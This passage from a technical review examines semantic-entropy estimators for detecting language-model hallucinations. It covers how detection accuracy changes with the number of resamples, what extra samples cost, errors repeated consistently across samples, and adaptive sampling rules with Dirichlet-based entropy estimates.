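With more categories than samples, SENECA had the lowest error in all eight families. Its lead over Chao–Shen was large for even distributions but only 0.01 for the uneven one. The uneven distribution is probably closer to the answers of a model that usually gives one answer and sometimes gives a few others.

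The James–Stein estimator, which moves the observed shares towards equality, had the lowest error in four of the eight families when there were no more categories than samples. McCabe and Huang say it may be preferable if a user knows in advance that the sample covers the categories well. That could apply to many factual questions, where a model gives only two or three different answers. But James–Stein lost its advantage when they doubled the sample to twenty, and they note that other estimators may do better with large samples. If all the resamples fall into one cluster, SENECA gives zero, as the plug-in estimator does.

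No entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution. In these simulations, the estimators with the least bias on large sets of categories, such as Chao–Shen, also tended to vary most between samples. Ciosek and colleagues use a Bayesian estimator instead.

### Why better entropy may not mean better detection

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering every question's entropy by 0.2 nats wouldn't change it. The real bias is larger for questions with more possible meanings, but it mostly preserves the order too. In the earlier examples, true entropies of 1.17 and 4.61 become 1.00 and 2.24 on average with ten resamples, so the gap shrinks but the more uncertain question still scores higher.

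With five resamples, the Miller–Madow correction can't change the ranking. Among the seven possible patterns of cluster sizes, those with more clusters always have higher entropy, so adding a fixed amount for each extra cluster keeps them in order. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, which sampled five answers at each reasoning step, found that the correction could be as large as 0.4 nats but would not have changed whether any chain's entropy counted as steadily falling.

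With ten resamples, a correction can reverse the order of two questions:

| Cluster sizes | Plug-in | Miller–Madow | Chao–Shen | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 2 |
| 8, 1 and 1 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 3 |

The corrected order may be right for entropy, since two answers that each appear only once do suggest that more meanings are possible, but it is probably wrong for detection. If the model is well calibrated and the judged answer belongs to the largest cluster, that answer is wrong about 40% of the time on the first question and 20% on the second. The risk depends on how much probability lies outside the judged answer's cluster, not on how many meanings share that probability.

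A more accurate entropy estimate is still useful when the value itself matters, for example when comparing models that were sampled different numbers of times. It should also make a threshold less sensitive to changes in the number of samples, N.

### Which estimators detected more wrong answers

McCabe and colleagues compared eleven scores on three of the datasets with the same five models. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score's rank.

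| Score | Compares answers by | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Graded count ($U_{EigV}$) | Entailment probabilities | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | Entailment network | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count | Clusters and entailment probabilities | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy | Nothing; uses token probabilities | 3–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | Clusters and entailment probabilities | 4–5 |
| SNNE | Overlap in wording | 6 |
| Plain count, Good–Turing count, plug-in entropy, Chao–Shen entropy, probability-weighted semantic entropy | Clusters | 7–11 |

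The hybrid entropy beat every other direct estimate of semantic entropy. But the correction for unseen meanings doesn't seem to be the reason, because the Good–Turing count and Chao–Shen entropy also make it and were no better than the plain count and plug-in entropy. All five scores in the last row depend on a strict division into clusters, while the six above them use some finer measure of similarity or probability.

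A likely explanation is that many of the wrong answers semantic entropy misses come from questions whose sampled answers all fall in one cluster. Chao–Shen and SENECA give every such question an entropy of zero. The graded count can separate these questions, because ten answers in one cluster may still entail each other with different degrees of confidence. If the graded count is 1.3 for such a question, the hybrid entropy is 0.20 instead of 0.

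The detection tests in *SENECA* fit this explanation. They covered six datasets and five models, most of them different from the earlier ones. The graded count again had the highest overall AUROC, followed by the hybrid entropy and then SENECA-U, a variant of SENECA that takes its number of meanings from the graded count. Five estimators that use only cluster sizes, including Chao–Shen, James–Stein and standard SENECA, did slightly better than plug-in entropy. Their AUROCs were within about 0.00055 of each other, although their errors in the simulations had differed by a factor of two or more. Ten answers can form only 42 patterns of cluster sizes, and methods that use only those sizes can differ only in how they rank the patterns. *SENECA* notes that this kind of detection is a ranking task, which doesn't strictly test how well a method estimates entropy.

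Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy in *Mind the Unseen Mass*. Their estimator, SHADE, combines an estimate of coverage with a measure of the entailment network, and gives the network measure more weight when coverage is low. The table compares the average error in the number of meanings, again relative to 100 samples, with the average AUROC on four datasets.

| Method | 5 resamples: error / AUROC | 10 resamples: error / AUROC |
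|---|---|---|
| SHADE | 2.86 / 0.694 | 3.01 / 0.694 |
| Plain count of clusters | 4.18 / 0.677 | 3.65 / 0.701 |
| Plug-in entropy | not applicable / 0.671 | not applicable / 0.705 |

SHADE estimated the number of meanings more accurately at both sample sizes, but it detected wrong answers better only with five resamples. Pan and colleagues attribute the mismatch to label noise and to how well the scores separate right from wrong answers. They report no confidence intervals, and the differences in AUROC are at most 0.023. They also list discrete semantic entropy separately from plug-in entropy, although they define the two identically. With ten resamples, the AUROC is 0.649 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.705 for plug-in entropy. This gap is unexplained, which makes the smaller differences hard to trust.

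With five to ten resamples, the plain count had the largest average error of any method in that study, yet it detected wrong answers about as well as plug-in entropy. The two scores rank most questions alike. With five resamples, their rankings differ only because the count ties a 4–1 split with a 3–2 split, and a 3–1–1 split with a 2–2–1 split. The count is also too low for nearly every question, and the error grows with the number of meanings the model could express, so the questions with the most meanings still tend to have the highest counts.

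## Measured gains from additional samples

Drawing more resamples reduces the random error in a score and the number of meanings the sample misses. It also improves detection, though each extra resample tends to help less than the one before. On short answers, going from two resamples to five makes a clear difference, and going from five to ten makes a small one. Gains beyond ten are hard to distinguish from chance.

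### Why the gains shrink

A wrong answer can get a similar score to a right one because the model gives it consistently, and no number of additional samples will change that. Random error in the estimated score can also cause this, but that error shrinks as the number of samples (N) rises.

Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true scores among right answers, and assume it is the same among wrong ones. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance that comes from drawing a single resample. A score averaged over N resamples then has variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/N$, and only the second part depends on N. If wrong answers score higher than right ones by $\Delta$ on average, the difference between a random wrong answer and a random right one has mean $\Delta$ and twice that variance. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. For roughly normal scores, that is

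$$AUROC \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2(\tau^2+\sigma^2/N)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As an illustration, take $\Delta = 0.4$, $\tau = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.45$, which is the standard deviation of one yes-or-no comparison when true agreement is about 0.72.

| Resamples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

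Going from one resample to five adds 0.10. The next five add less than 0.03, and the ten after that add less than 0.02. The ceiling of 0.87 depends only on $\Delta$ and $\tau$. If the true scores of right and wrong answers overlapped more, with $\tau$ at 0.4, the ceiling would be 0.76 and five resamples would reach 0.74.

Once N is fairly large, the distance from the ceiling is roughly proportional to 1/N, so doubling N roughly halves it. The gain from the last doubling is therefore a rough estimate of the total that further resamples could add. In the illustration, going from five to ten resamples adds 0.026, and all the resamples after the tenth could add 0.034.

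The formula doesn't account for the many ties in real scores, the differences in sampling error between questions, or the way the bias of plug-in entropy changes with N. It also implies that accuracy never falls as N rises, which isn't true of every real detector.

### Short answers

Ciosek and colleagues had 100 stored answers to each question, so they could draw samples of any size from the same set. The choice of questions therefore has little effect on comparisons between sample counts. The table shows the AUROC of plug-in semantic entropy with two resamples and with five. The models are chat or instruction-tuned and have 7, 3 and 24 billion parameters.

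| Dataset | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.652 → 0.730 | 0.640 → 0.732 | 0.647 → 0.762 |
| SQuAD | 0.654 → 0.756 | 0.608 → 0.707 | 0.618 → 0.719 |
| SVAMP | 0.748 → 0.849 | 0.761 → 0.860 | 0.793 → 0.866 |
| TriviaQA | 0.670 → 0.734 | 0.699 → 0.775 | 0.638 → 0.688 |

AUROC rose in all 12 cases, by an average of 0.09, compared with only 0.05 for the same step in the illustration. One likely reason for the larger gain is that semantic entropy compares the resamples with each other, so two resamples provide just one comparison. With a single resample, the entropy is zero for every question, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

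The AUROC curves flatten after five resamples. For Llama 2, the average AUROC over the four datasets was 0.681 with two resamples, 0.733 with three, 0.767 with five and 0.794 with eight. The third resample added 0.052, the next two about 0.017 each, and the three after that about 0.009 each. For Llama 3.2 on TriviaQA, going from five resamples to nine raised the AUROC from 0.775 to 0.793. If the remaining shortfall from the maximum AUROC is inversely proportional to the number of resamples, unlimited resamples would add only another 0.02 to 0.03. Pan and colleagues' AUROC for plug-in entropy also rose by about 0.03 between five resamples and ten.

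Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 resamples on CoQA with three of their OPT models and found no significant improvement beyond ten. They also used ten for TriviaQA, although answers vary more there. When the largest model was wrong, its ten resamples contained an average of 3.9 different meanings on TriviaQA and 1.8 on CoQA. The CoQA result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from more than ten resamples on TriviaQA.

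They also found that semantic entropy made better use of extra samples than length-normalised entropy, which ignores meaning. Its lead grew with the number of resamples on both datasets. They attribute this to the way it handles duplicates. (Beam search avoids exact duplicates altogether, and on TriviaQA it reached most of its accuracy with three to five candidates.)

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested a wider set of scores with four models on questions that included arithmetic and multiple choice. They also report that each additional response improves detection less as the number of responses rises. All their agreement scores worked less well when the sampled responses varied little. Drawing more responses at the same temperature then mostly produces more copies of the same answer.

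### Long passages

The best-known result for long text comes from the 2023 tests by Manakul and colleagues on GPT-3 passages. For the version of SelfCheckGPT in which a language model judges whether the resamples support each sentence, the rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.764 with four resamples to 0.783 with twenty. With 238 passages, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.025. Both correlations use the same passages, so the comparison is more precise than those standard errors imply, but a gain of 0.019 is small for five times as many resamples.

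The method of comparison mattered more than the number of resamples:

| Comparison method | Resamples | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT judges support | 20 | 0.783 |
| ChatGPT judges support | 4 | 0.764 |
| GPT-3 judges support | 4 | 0.747 |
| Entailment model | 20 | 0.738 |
| Word counts | 20 | 0.649 |

With only four resamples, both language models did better on this measure than the entailment model did with twenty.

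The versions based on counting words or short phrases needed the most resamples before their accuracy levelled off. The version in the table counts how often each word occurs across the passages and scores a sentence by its rarest word. In a small sample, many correct but specific words, such as the name of a town, may occur only once, and the method can't distinguish them from invented ones without more passages. A language model given the resamples can recognise the same fact in different words.

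A system that flags individual sentences probably needs more than four resamples. The comparison between four and twenty resamples covers only passage scores, which average over about eight sentences, so much of the random error cancels. Suppose half of all possible resamples would support each sentence. With four resamples, a sentence's score has a standard error of 0.25, and the average over eight sentences would have a standard error of about 0.09 if the errors were independent. They aren't fully independent, because every sentence is checked against the same resamples, but averaging still helps.

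The gain on long passages can't be compared directly with the gains on short answers, because it is a change in correlation and the others are changes in AUROC. Both sets of results level off early as the number of samples grows.

### Whether accuracy falls beyond ten samples

Pawar and colleagues repeated their experiment with 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 and 20 resamples. Ten resamples gave the highest average AUROC across six text datasets, though the best number varied between datasets. They conclude that extra samples don't consistently improve detection, but it remains unclear whether the lower averages at 15 and 20 reflect a real decline.

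The reported confidence intervals for GPT-4.1-mini imply a standard error of about 0.016 for the six-dataset average of plain semantic entropy and 0.026 for one version of the stacked classifier. If results at two sample counts have a correlation of 0.7, a difference between them has to reach about 0.02 for semantic entropy, or 0.04 for the classifier, to be significant. Between a third and a half of the variance comes from Long-Text QA, which has only 30 questions but has the same weight in the average as each of the other datasets. Even if the number of resamples made no difference, ten resamples would score highest one time in six.

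The comparison may also have favored ten resamples. Ten was the default, so the researchers probably chose the clustering threshold and the classifier's settings to suit it. A different sample count might have performed best if the threshold had been tuned at 20.

Such dips also occur in larger experiments. For Llama 3.2 on SVAMP, Ciosek and colleagues measured 0.860 with five resamples, 0.844 with six and 0.847 with seven. The most likely explanation is chance variation in the draws.

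However, detection accuracy can fall as samples are added. Suppose all right answers have a true agreement of 0.9, half of the wrong answers have 0.3, and the other half have 0.95 because the model repeats those errors more consistently than its right answers. The AUROC of the agreement score is then 0.64 with one resample, 0.69 with five and 0.67 with ten, and it approaches 0.50 as N grows. Five resamples are enough to separate the low-agreement errors from the right answers. Further resamples mainly make it clearer that the consistent errors have higher agreement than the right answers.

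SQuAD may be a mild case of this. With GPT-4.1-mini, plain semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.45 there, so right answers varied slightly more than wrong ones. Pawar and colleagues report that the difference was significant (p = 0.028, not corrected for multiple tests). If the pattern is real, measuring entropy more precisely would probably move the AUROC further below 0.5.

Semantic entropy can also get worse because it gives more weight to rare answers as N rises. Suppose a model gives two answers to question A, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and six answers to question B, one with probability 0.75 and five with probability 0.05 each. A well-calibrated model's most likely answer is wrong 40% of the time on A and 25% of the time on B, so A should have the higher uncertainty score.

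| Resamples | Average entropy, question A | Average entropy, question B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The average scores are in the right order with two resamples, about equal with five, and in the wrong order with ten. An agreement rate avoids this reversal because it does not have the bias that causes it.

The stacked classifier has a different weakness because some of its inputs are ranges and extreme values across the resamples. An average stabilizes as N grows, but a maximum can keep rising, so a larger sample doesn't necessarily make the maximum more informative.

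Performance could therefore fall beyond ten resamples, but the sweep is too noisy to establish this, and the same noise could hide a small gain. For cheque reading, which the researchers scored separately, more resamples generally helped the best semantic score with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, while the classifiers changed comparatively little. However, the best semantic score is the strongest of several at each setting, and choosing it after seeing the results makes them look somewhat better than any one score would.

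### What extra samples cost

The compute needed to generate samples is proportional to N, while the number of comparisons depends on the score. A score that compares each sample with the answer being judged needs N comparisons, and one that compares every pair of samples needs $N(N-1)/2$.

Clustering usually takes fewer comparisons than checking every pair of answers. Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. If N answers contain K meanings, this takes at most $K(K-1)/2 + K(N-K)$ comparisons, which grows linearly with N if K stays the same.

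| Resamples | With judged answer only | Clustering, 2 meanings (at most) | Clustering, 4 meanings (at most) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 30 | 45 |
| 20 | 20 | 37 | 70 | 190 |

On TriviaQA, the largest OPT model's answers had an average of about two meanings for questions it got right and about four for questions it got wrong. Each comparison can require two runs of the entailment model, one in each direction. Scores that use graded similarities, such as the graded count in the previous section, require comparing every pair of answers. Converting the answers to vectors reduces the work, because the embedding model runs only once per answer and the comparisons are then simple arithmetic.

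If generating an answer takes $g$ units of compute and comparing two answers takes $c$, comparing all pairs takes more compute than generating the answers once N exceeds $2g/c + 1$. Kuhn and colleagues found that comparing two answers with a small entailment model was much faster than generating a single token. If generating an answer takes as much compute as 20 comparisons, comparing all pairs takes more compute than generation only above 41 resamples. If a large language model does the comparing and each comparison takes as much compute as generating a short answer, the comparisons take more from four resamples onwards.

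For long passages, comparing resamples can involve processing far more text than generating them. The GPT-3 passages averaged about 185 tokens and eight sentences. With 20 resamples, the best version of SelfCheckGPT requires 160 judgements per passage and processes nearly 30,000 tokens of resampled text, although the resamples contain only about 3,700 tokens. Using four resamples reduces the number of judgements to 32. Manakul and colleagues call the best version computationally heavy and suggest that the entailment version may be the most practical.

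Generating answers with reasoning models is expensive. At the earlier figure of about 80 cents for ten answers, going from five resamples to ten adds 40 cents per question, and going from ten to twenty adds another 80 cents. With the gains from the illustration, each 0.01 increase in AUROC costs about 15 cents in the first step and 50 cents in the second.

A developer can measure the curve for a new task by generating 20 answers per question once, then drawing smaller samples from them to test each value of N. Ciosek and colleagues needed more than a week on one graphics processor to generate their stored answers, but only about 12 minutes on an ordinary processor to estimate the entropies.

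A score scaled to run from 0 to 1 still needs a new threshold when N changes. The toolkit by Bouchard and Chauhan turns semantic entropy into a confidence score by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of responses, so it rises with N. If 80% of the responses have one meaning and 20% another, the confidence is 0.69 with five responses, 0.78 with ten and 0.83 with twenty.

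## Hallucinations repeated in every sample

More resamples make an agreement score more precise, but they don't help detect a wrong answer that the model gives as consistently as its right ones. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer with a probability of 0.98. Ten resamples will include a different answer in 18% of runs ($1 - 0.98^{10}$), and fifty resamples in 64%. The figures are the same for a right answer with a probability of 0.98, so a rule that flags any disagreement flags both equally often. The share of errors repeated in every sample therefore limits how many errors a detector can catch by disagreement.

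### How often errors repeat

In tests by Pawar and colleagues, the share of hallucinations with a semantic entropy of zero ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on Financial Summaries. Flagging any disagreement in meaning between samples could therefore catch at most 61% of the hallucinations on AmbigQA and 1% on Financial Summaries.

The 99% probably overstates how often the model repeated itself exactly. The program put two summaries in the same cluster if the similarity of their vectors was at least 0.90, and summaries that differ in one name or figure can easily reach that threshold. With GPT-5.4, a score that uses the similarities without forming clusters had an AUROC of 0.75 on this dataset, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy, so its resamples differed in informative ways that were lost in clustering. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, the same score reached only 0.47.

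*Confidently Wrong* (2026) drew eight resamples for each question about company finances, at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.8. Unanimous wrong answers made up 19% of the total for Qwen3-8B, 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's accuracy was 70% and Llama's was 60%, so if these are shares of all answers, as the wording suggests, about 63% of Qwen's errors were unanimous, compared with about 13% of Llama's.

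Common misconceptions are a likely source of repeated errors. On TruthfulQA, which tests for them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an average semantic entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58. Aichberger and colleagues got an AUROC of at least 0.78 on the same benchmark with older OPT models and a different formula, so the extent of the problem may depend on the model.

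A model can also repeat an error on a question it is able to answer correctly. *HACK* selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then asked them again after an everyday opening such as "Could you help me with some tricky question?" Some of the answers became wrong, and 9% to 43% of these errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty.

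With semantic entropy at T = 1, the share of errors classed as certain was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions for Mistral-7B, and 23% and 31% for its instruction-tuned version. The earlier finding that such errors were more common at T = 0.5 comes from these two models. An error counted as certain if the entropy was below a threshold chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the resamples didn't all have to agree. The prompts were also designed to induce errors, so the shares may differ in ordinary use.

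### Larger models and tuned models

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted repeated errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer from greedy decoding, they drew 15 more samples at T = 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise. On both TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

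The low temperature inflates these counts. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 and there is only one alternative, all 15 resamples will match it 21% of the time at T = 1 but 83% at T = 0.5. The low temperature doesn't explain why the two kinds of error changed so differently with model size, though larger models may also have sharper distributions.

If the number of self-consistent errors stays constant while inconsistent errors disappear, detection gets worse as the model improves. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. AUROC averages over wrong answers, so it would be about 0.80 if 20% of the errors were self-consistent and about 0.67 if 50% were.

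*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found a different trend when measuring how often a model was wrong despite having the right answer available internally. The share of such errors rose from 16% in a model with 0.8 billion parameters to 47% in one with 70 billion. This isn't a count of repeated errors, since a model that has the right answer available may give it in some resamples.

Instruction tuning seems to matter at least as much as size. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many of these confident errors, with the count rising from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B. In a separate comparison of three model pairs, tuned models without the chat template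 still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

Huang and colleagues resampled each confident error ten times at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.9. For 68.4% of the errors from tuned models, all ten resamples gave the same false answer. These settings make repetition likely because, when only two tokens are plausible, top-p truncation removes the less likely one once the other's probability at T = 1 reaches about 0.82. Most tokens in these answers were probably above that threshold.

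Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the tuned ones. The confident errors can explain only part of this drop, because they were only 5% to 16% of the tuned models' errors. Even if they all had lower semantic entropy than every right answer, an AUROC of 0.78 on the other errors would still give at least 0.65 overall. Many of the less confident errors must also have become harder to detect, unless the 0.51 comes from a selected group of questions.

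### Whether a higher temperature exposes them

Raising the temperature can expose an error if the model assigns it a lower probability than it assigns its correct answers. For three hypothetical one-token answers, the table shows the chance that at least one of ten resamples differs from the original.

| Answer and its probability at T = 1 | Alternatives | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
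| Wrong, 0.98 | One | 18% | 51% | 74% |
| Right, 0.9999 | One | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
| Right, 0.99 | 1,000, all equally unlikely | 10% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

At T = 1, the first two answers differ too little for ten resamples to separate them reliably. Raising the temperature to 1.5 helps a great deal, because the resamples then disagree in half of all runs for the wrong answer, but still almost never for the right one.

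The third answer shows how a higher temperature can disturb correct answers. At T = 1 the model gives it a probability of 99%, more than it gives the wrong answer, and the remaining 1% is divided among 1,000 unlikely tokens. At T = 1.5 those tokens have a combined probability of about 32%, and the right answer looks much less certain than the wrong one. Top-p at 0.9 makes this worse because it keeps nearly 700 of the unlikely tokens but removes the only alternative to the wrong answer, so the wrong answer appears in every sample.

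If a right answer and a wrong answer had the same probability and one alternative each, the model would sample them equally often at every temperature.

Real data rarely show which of these cases applies. Pawar and colleagues saw the single-cluster share on HotpotQA drop from 89% to 79%, but these figures cover all questions, so the newly split ones could have had right or wrong answers. With GPT-4.1-mini at T = 1.0, plain semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 on this dataset, which suggests that right answers split about as often as wrong ones. Even at the lower share, about four in five questions had no disagreement.

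Some evidence also suggests that raising the temperature seldom produces a correct answer that sampling at lower temperatures missed. *HACK* sorted 1,000 trivia questions by whether a model answered them correctly always, sometimes or never, and repeated this with eight configurations, including temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. On average, any two configurations gave the same label to 92% to 94% of the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that tuned models may give similar answers even when they are unsure, and that more aggressive decoding adds cost and instability.

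### Other sources of evidence

Small differences in certainty can take a very large sample to detect. If an answer has a probability of 0.98, a program would need 149 resamples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. If the model reports its token probabilities, the program can distinguish 0.98 from 0.9999 with a single response.

Pawar and colleagues tested their TopK score on the questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single cluster. The score adds the average entropy of the most probable tokens to a measure of how much the model's confidence varies between responses. The median score was higher for hallucinated answers than for good ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for good answers. An uninformative score would put about 50% there, so TopK was informative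 on the dataset with 21% and slightly worse than guessing on the one with 56%. The latter must be SQuAD, the only dataset on which the medians were reversed.

Tan and colleagues compared several kinds of evidence for detecting self-consistent and inconsistent errors. A probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled answers, that uses a model's internal states to recognise errors. The ranges below cover four models and two datasets.

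| Evidence | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model itself | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same, combined with a probe of a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to do poorly, because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for having no disagreement among samples. The drops in the other rows are more informative. Token probabilities did fairly well on inconsistent errors but were often little better than guessing on self-consistent ones. Probes held up best in these tests, but they require labels and access to the model's internal states. Their AUROC on self-consistent errors also fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when the researchers trained them on one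 dataset and tested them on the other.

The second model reads the first model's answer rather than answering the question itself, and a separate probe examines the second model's internal states. Some of the benefit comes from using a larger model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, Qwen's own probe scored 0.825, and adding a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 or 0.845. A probe of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 on its own, and combining it with Qwen's probe added only 0.005.

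Changing the prompt is another option, and it needs no access to the model's internals. The errors in *HACK* all depend on wording, since the model had answered the plain version of each question correctly every time. However, high-certainty errors were more likely than others to persist when the prompt changed. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, an average of 18% of the high-certainty errors found with at least one of two prompts occurred with both, compared with 6% for randomly chosen errors.

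A second model's answer can also help if the two models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gives a more cautious view of agreement between models. It compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test, and found some shared confident errors. Both models were wrong on few questions, and in at least one comparison the overlap was not statistically significant. Multiple choice also makes it easier for two models to pick the same wrong answer by chance. Some of the shared errors may not be errors. On one question, all four models tested chose D, although the answer key lists B.

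## Varying the number of samples from question to question

The last few of ten resamples add little if a model gives the same answer every time, but ten may be too few if its answers vary. A program can draw a few resamples first and draw more only if the result is still unclear. In published tests, such methods needed roughly half the usual number of resamples. This reduction depends on access to token probabilities, and stopping early makes consistent errors even harder to catch.

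### A two-stage rule

A simple version draws three resamples and stops if all of them support the judged answer. Otherwise it draws seven more. If each resample supports the judged answer with probability $p$, the rule stops early with probability $p^3$, and the average number of resamples is

$$3 + 7(1-p^3)$$

When true agreement is 0.95, the rule stops after three resamples 86% of the time and uses 4.0 on average. When it is 0.6, the average rises to 8.5, but in 22% of runs the first three resamples happen to agree and the program finds no disagreement at all. Ten resamples would miss it only 0.6% of the time. A smaller first batch saves more and misses more:

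| First batch (of up to ten) | Average resamples, agreement 0.95 / 0.6 | No disagreement found, agreement 0.95 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 / 7.1 | 90% / 36% |
| 3 | 4.0 / 8.5 | 86% / 22% |
| 5 | 6.1 / 9.6 | 77% / 8% |
| All 10 | 10 / 10 | 60% / 0.6% |

A fair comparison matches the two-stage rule with a fixed sample size that uses the same average number of resamples. Suppose four-fifths of a model's answers are right, with a true agreement of 0.95, and the rest are wrong, with a true agreement of 0.6. The two-stage rule then uses an average of 4.9 resamples per question. The next table shows the results when the program flags every answer that fewer than 80% of its resamples support.

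| Rule | Average resamples | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 | 2.3% | 66% |
| 3, then 7 more if any disagree | 4.9 | 0.8% | 71% |
| Always 10 | 10 | 1.2% | 83% |

The two-stage rule catches more errors and raises fewer false alarms than drawing five samples for every question at the same cost. It doesn't perform as well as drawing ten samples for every question.

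Stopping on agreement also biases the agreement rate upward, whereas the rate is correct on average when N is fixed. Under the two-stage rule, three answers that agree by chance count as 100%, and the program never draws the resamples that would have corrected the rate. A true agreement of 0.6 is measured as 0.66 on average, and 0.95 as 0.98. A better score would treat three agreeing answers as weaker evidence than ten.

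### A belief about the entropy

Ciosek and colleagues built such a score for semantic entropy. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the shares that the meanings might have. It then calculates the mean and variance of the entropy under that distribution, rather than a single entropy from the observed shares.

The distribution is a Dirichlet, a standard choice for quantities that must add up to 1. If there are K possible meanings and meaning $j$ has appeared $c_j$ times in N resamples, the belief about the shares is

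$$\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha + c_1, \dots, \alpha + c_K)$$

The constant $\alpha$ acts like a small number of imaginary resamples of each meaning, so a meaning that hasn't appeared yet still gets some probability. The expected entropy has an exact formula, in which $\psi$ is the digamma function:

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\,\psi(1 + \alpha + c_j)$$

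With two possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, every split of probability between them is equally likely at the start. The expected entropy is 0.42 nats after three matching resamples and 0.25 nats after ten. The plug-in estimate is zero in both cases.

A real program doesn't know K. Ciosek and colleagues learn a prior for it by recording how many different meanings the model produces on 200 separate prompts. Nobody has to mark those answers right or wrong. For a new question, the program discards any K smaller than the number of meanings already seen and averages over the rest. The variance of the entropy then has two parts:

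$$\mathrm{Var}[h] = \mathbb{E}_K\big[\mathrm{Var}[h \mid K]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_K\big[\mathbb{E}[h \mid K]\big]$$

The first part is doubt about the shares, and the second is doubt about how many meanings there are. The program draws resamples one at a time until the total falls below a chosen limit $\gamma$. (The preprint prints this inequality the wrong way round, but it also explains that a larger $\gamma$ means fewer samples, which settles the intended direction.)

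### Why one answer can be enough

With counts alone, this stopping rule would behave oddly, stopping earlier when the resamples disagree than when they match. In the two-meaning example, the variance is 0.016 after a 2–1 split but 0.041 after three matching resamples, and it is still 0.026 after ten matching resamples.

This happens because entropy changes quickly when the top meaning's share is close to 1, so a small uncertainty about the share there produces a large uncertainty about the entropy. Moving the share from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the entropy by only 0.005 nats, while moving it from 0.95 to 1 changes it by 0.20 nats.

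Token probabilities remove most of that doubt. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, and both have appeared, then the meaning they share has a probability of at least 0.9. The program adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers seen in each cluster and rules out any set of shares that puts a cluster below its total. Ciosek and colleagues say this step is key to their good results.

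It also makes a single resample informative. Suppose again that there are two possible meanings and $\alpha$ is 1. If the first resample has a probability of 0.9, the entropy can't exceed 0.33, and its expected value is 0.19 with a variance of 0.008. If the first resample has a probability of 0.1, almost any entropy is still possible, and the expected value is 0.50 with a variance of 0.035. With $\gamma$ at 0.01, the program would stop after one resample in the first case and continue in the second.

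With one sample, the score differs between questions only because the probability of that sample differs, so it ranks questions much as the answer's likelihood would. Other detectors have long used likelihood directly. This makes the usefulness of one sample less surprising, though Ciosek and colleagues call it "completely counterintuitive" because the program has no second answer to compare it with.

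The bound is also much weaker for long answers. If each token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.12, even if every other likely answer means the same thing.

### Measured savings

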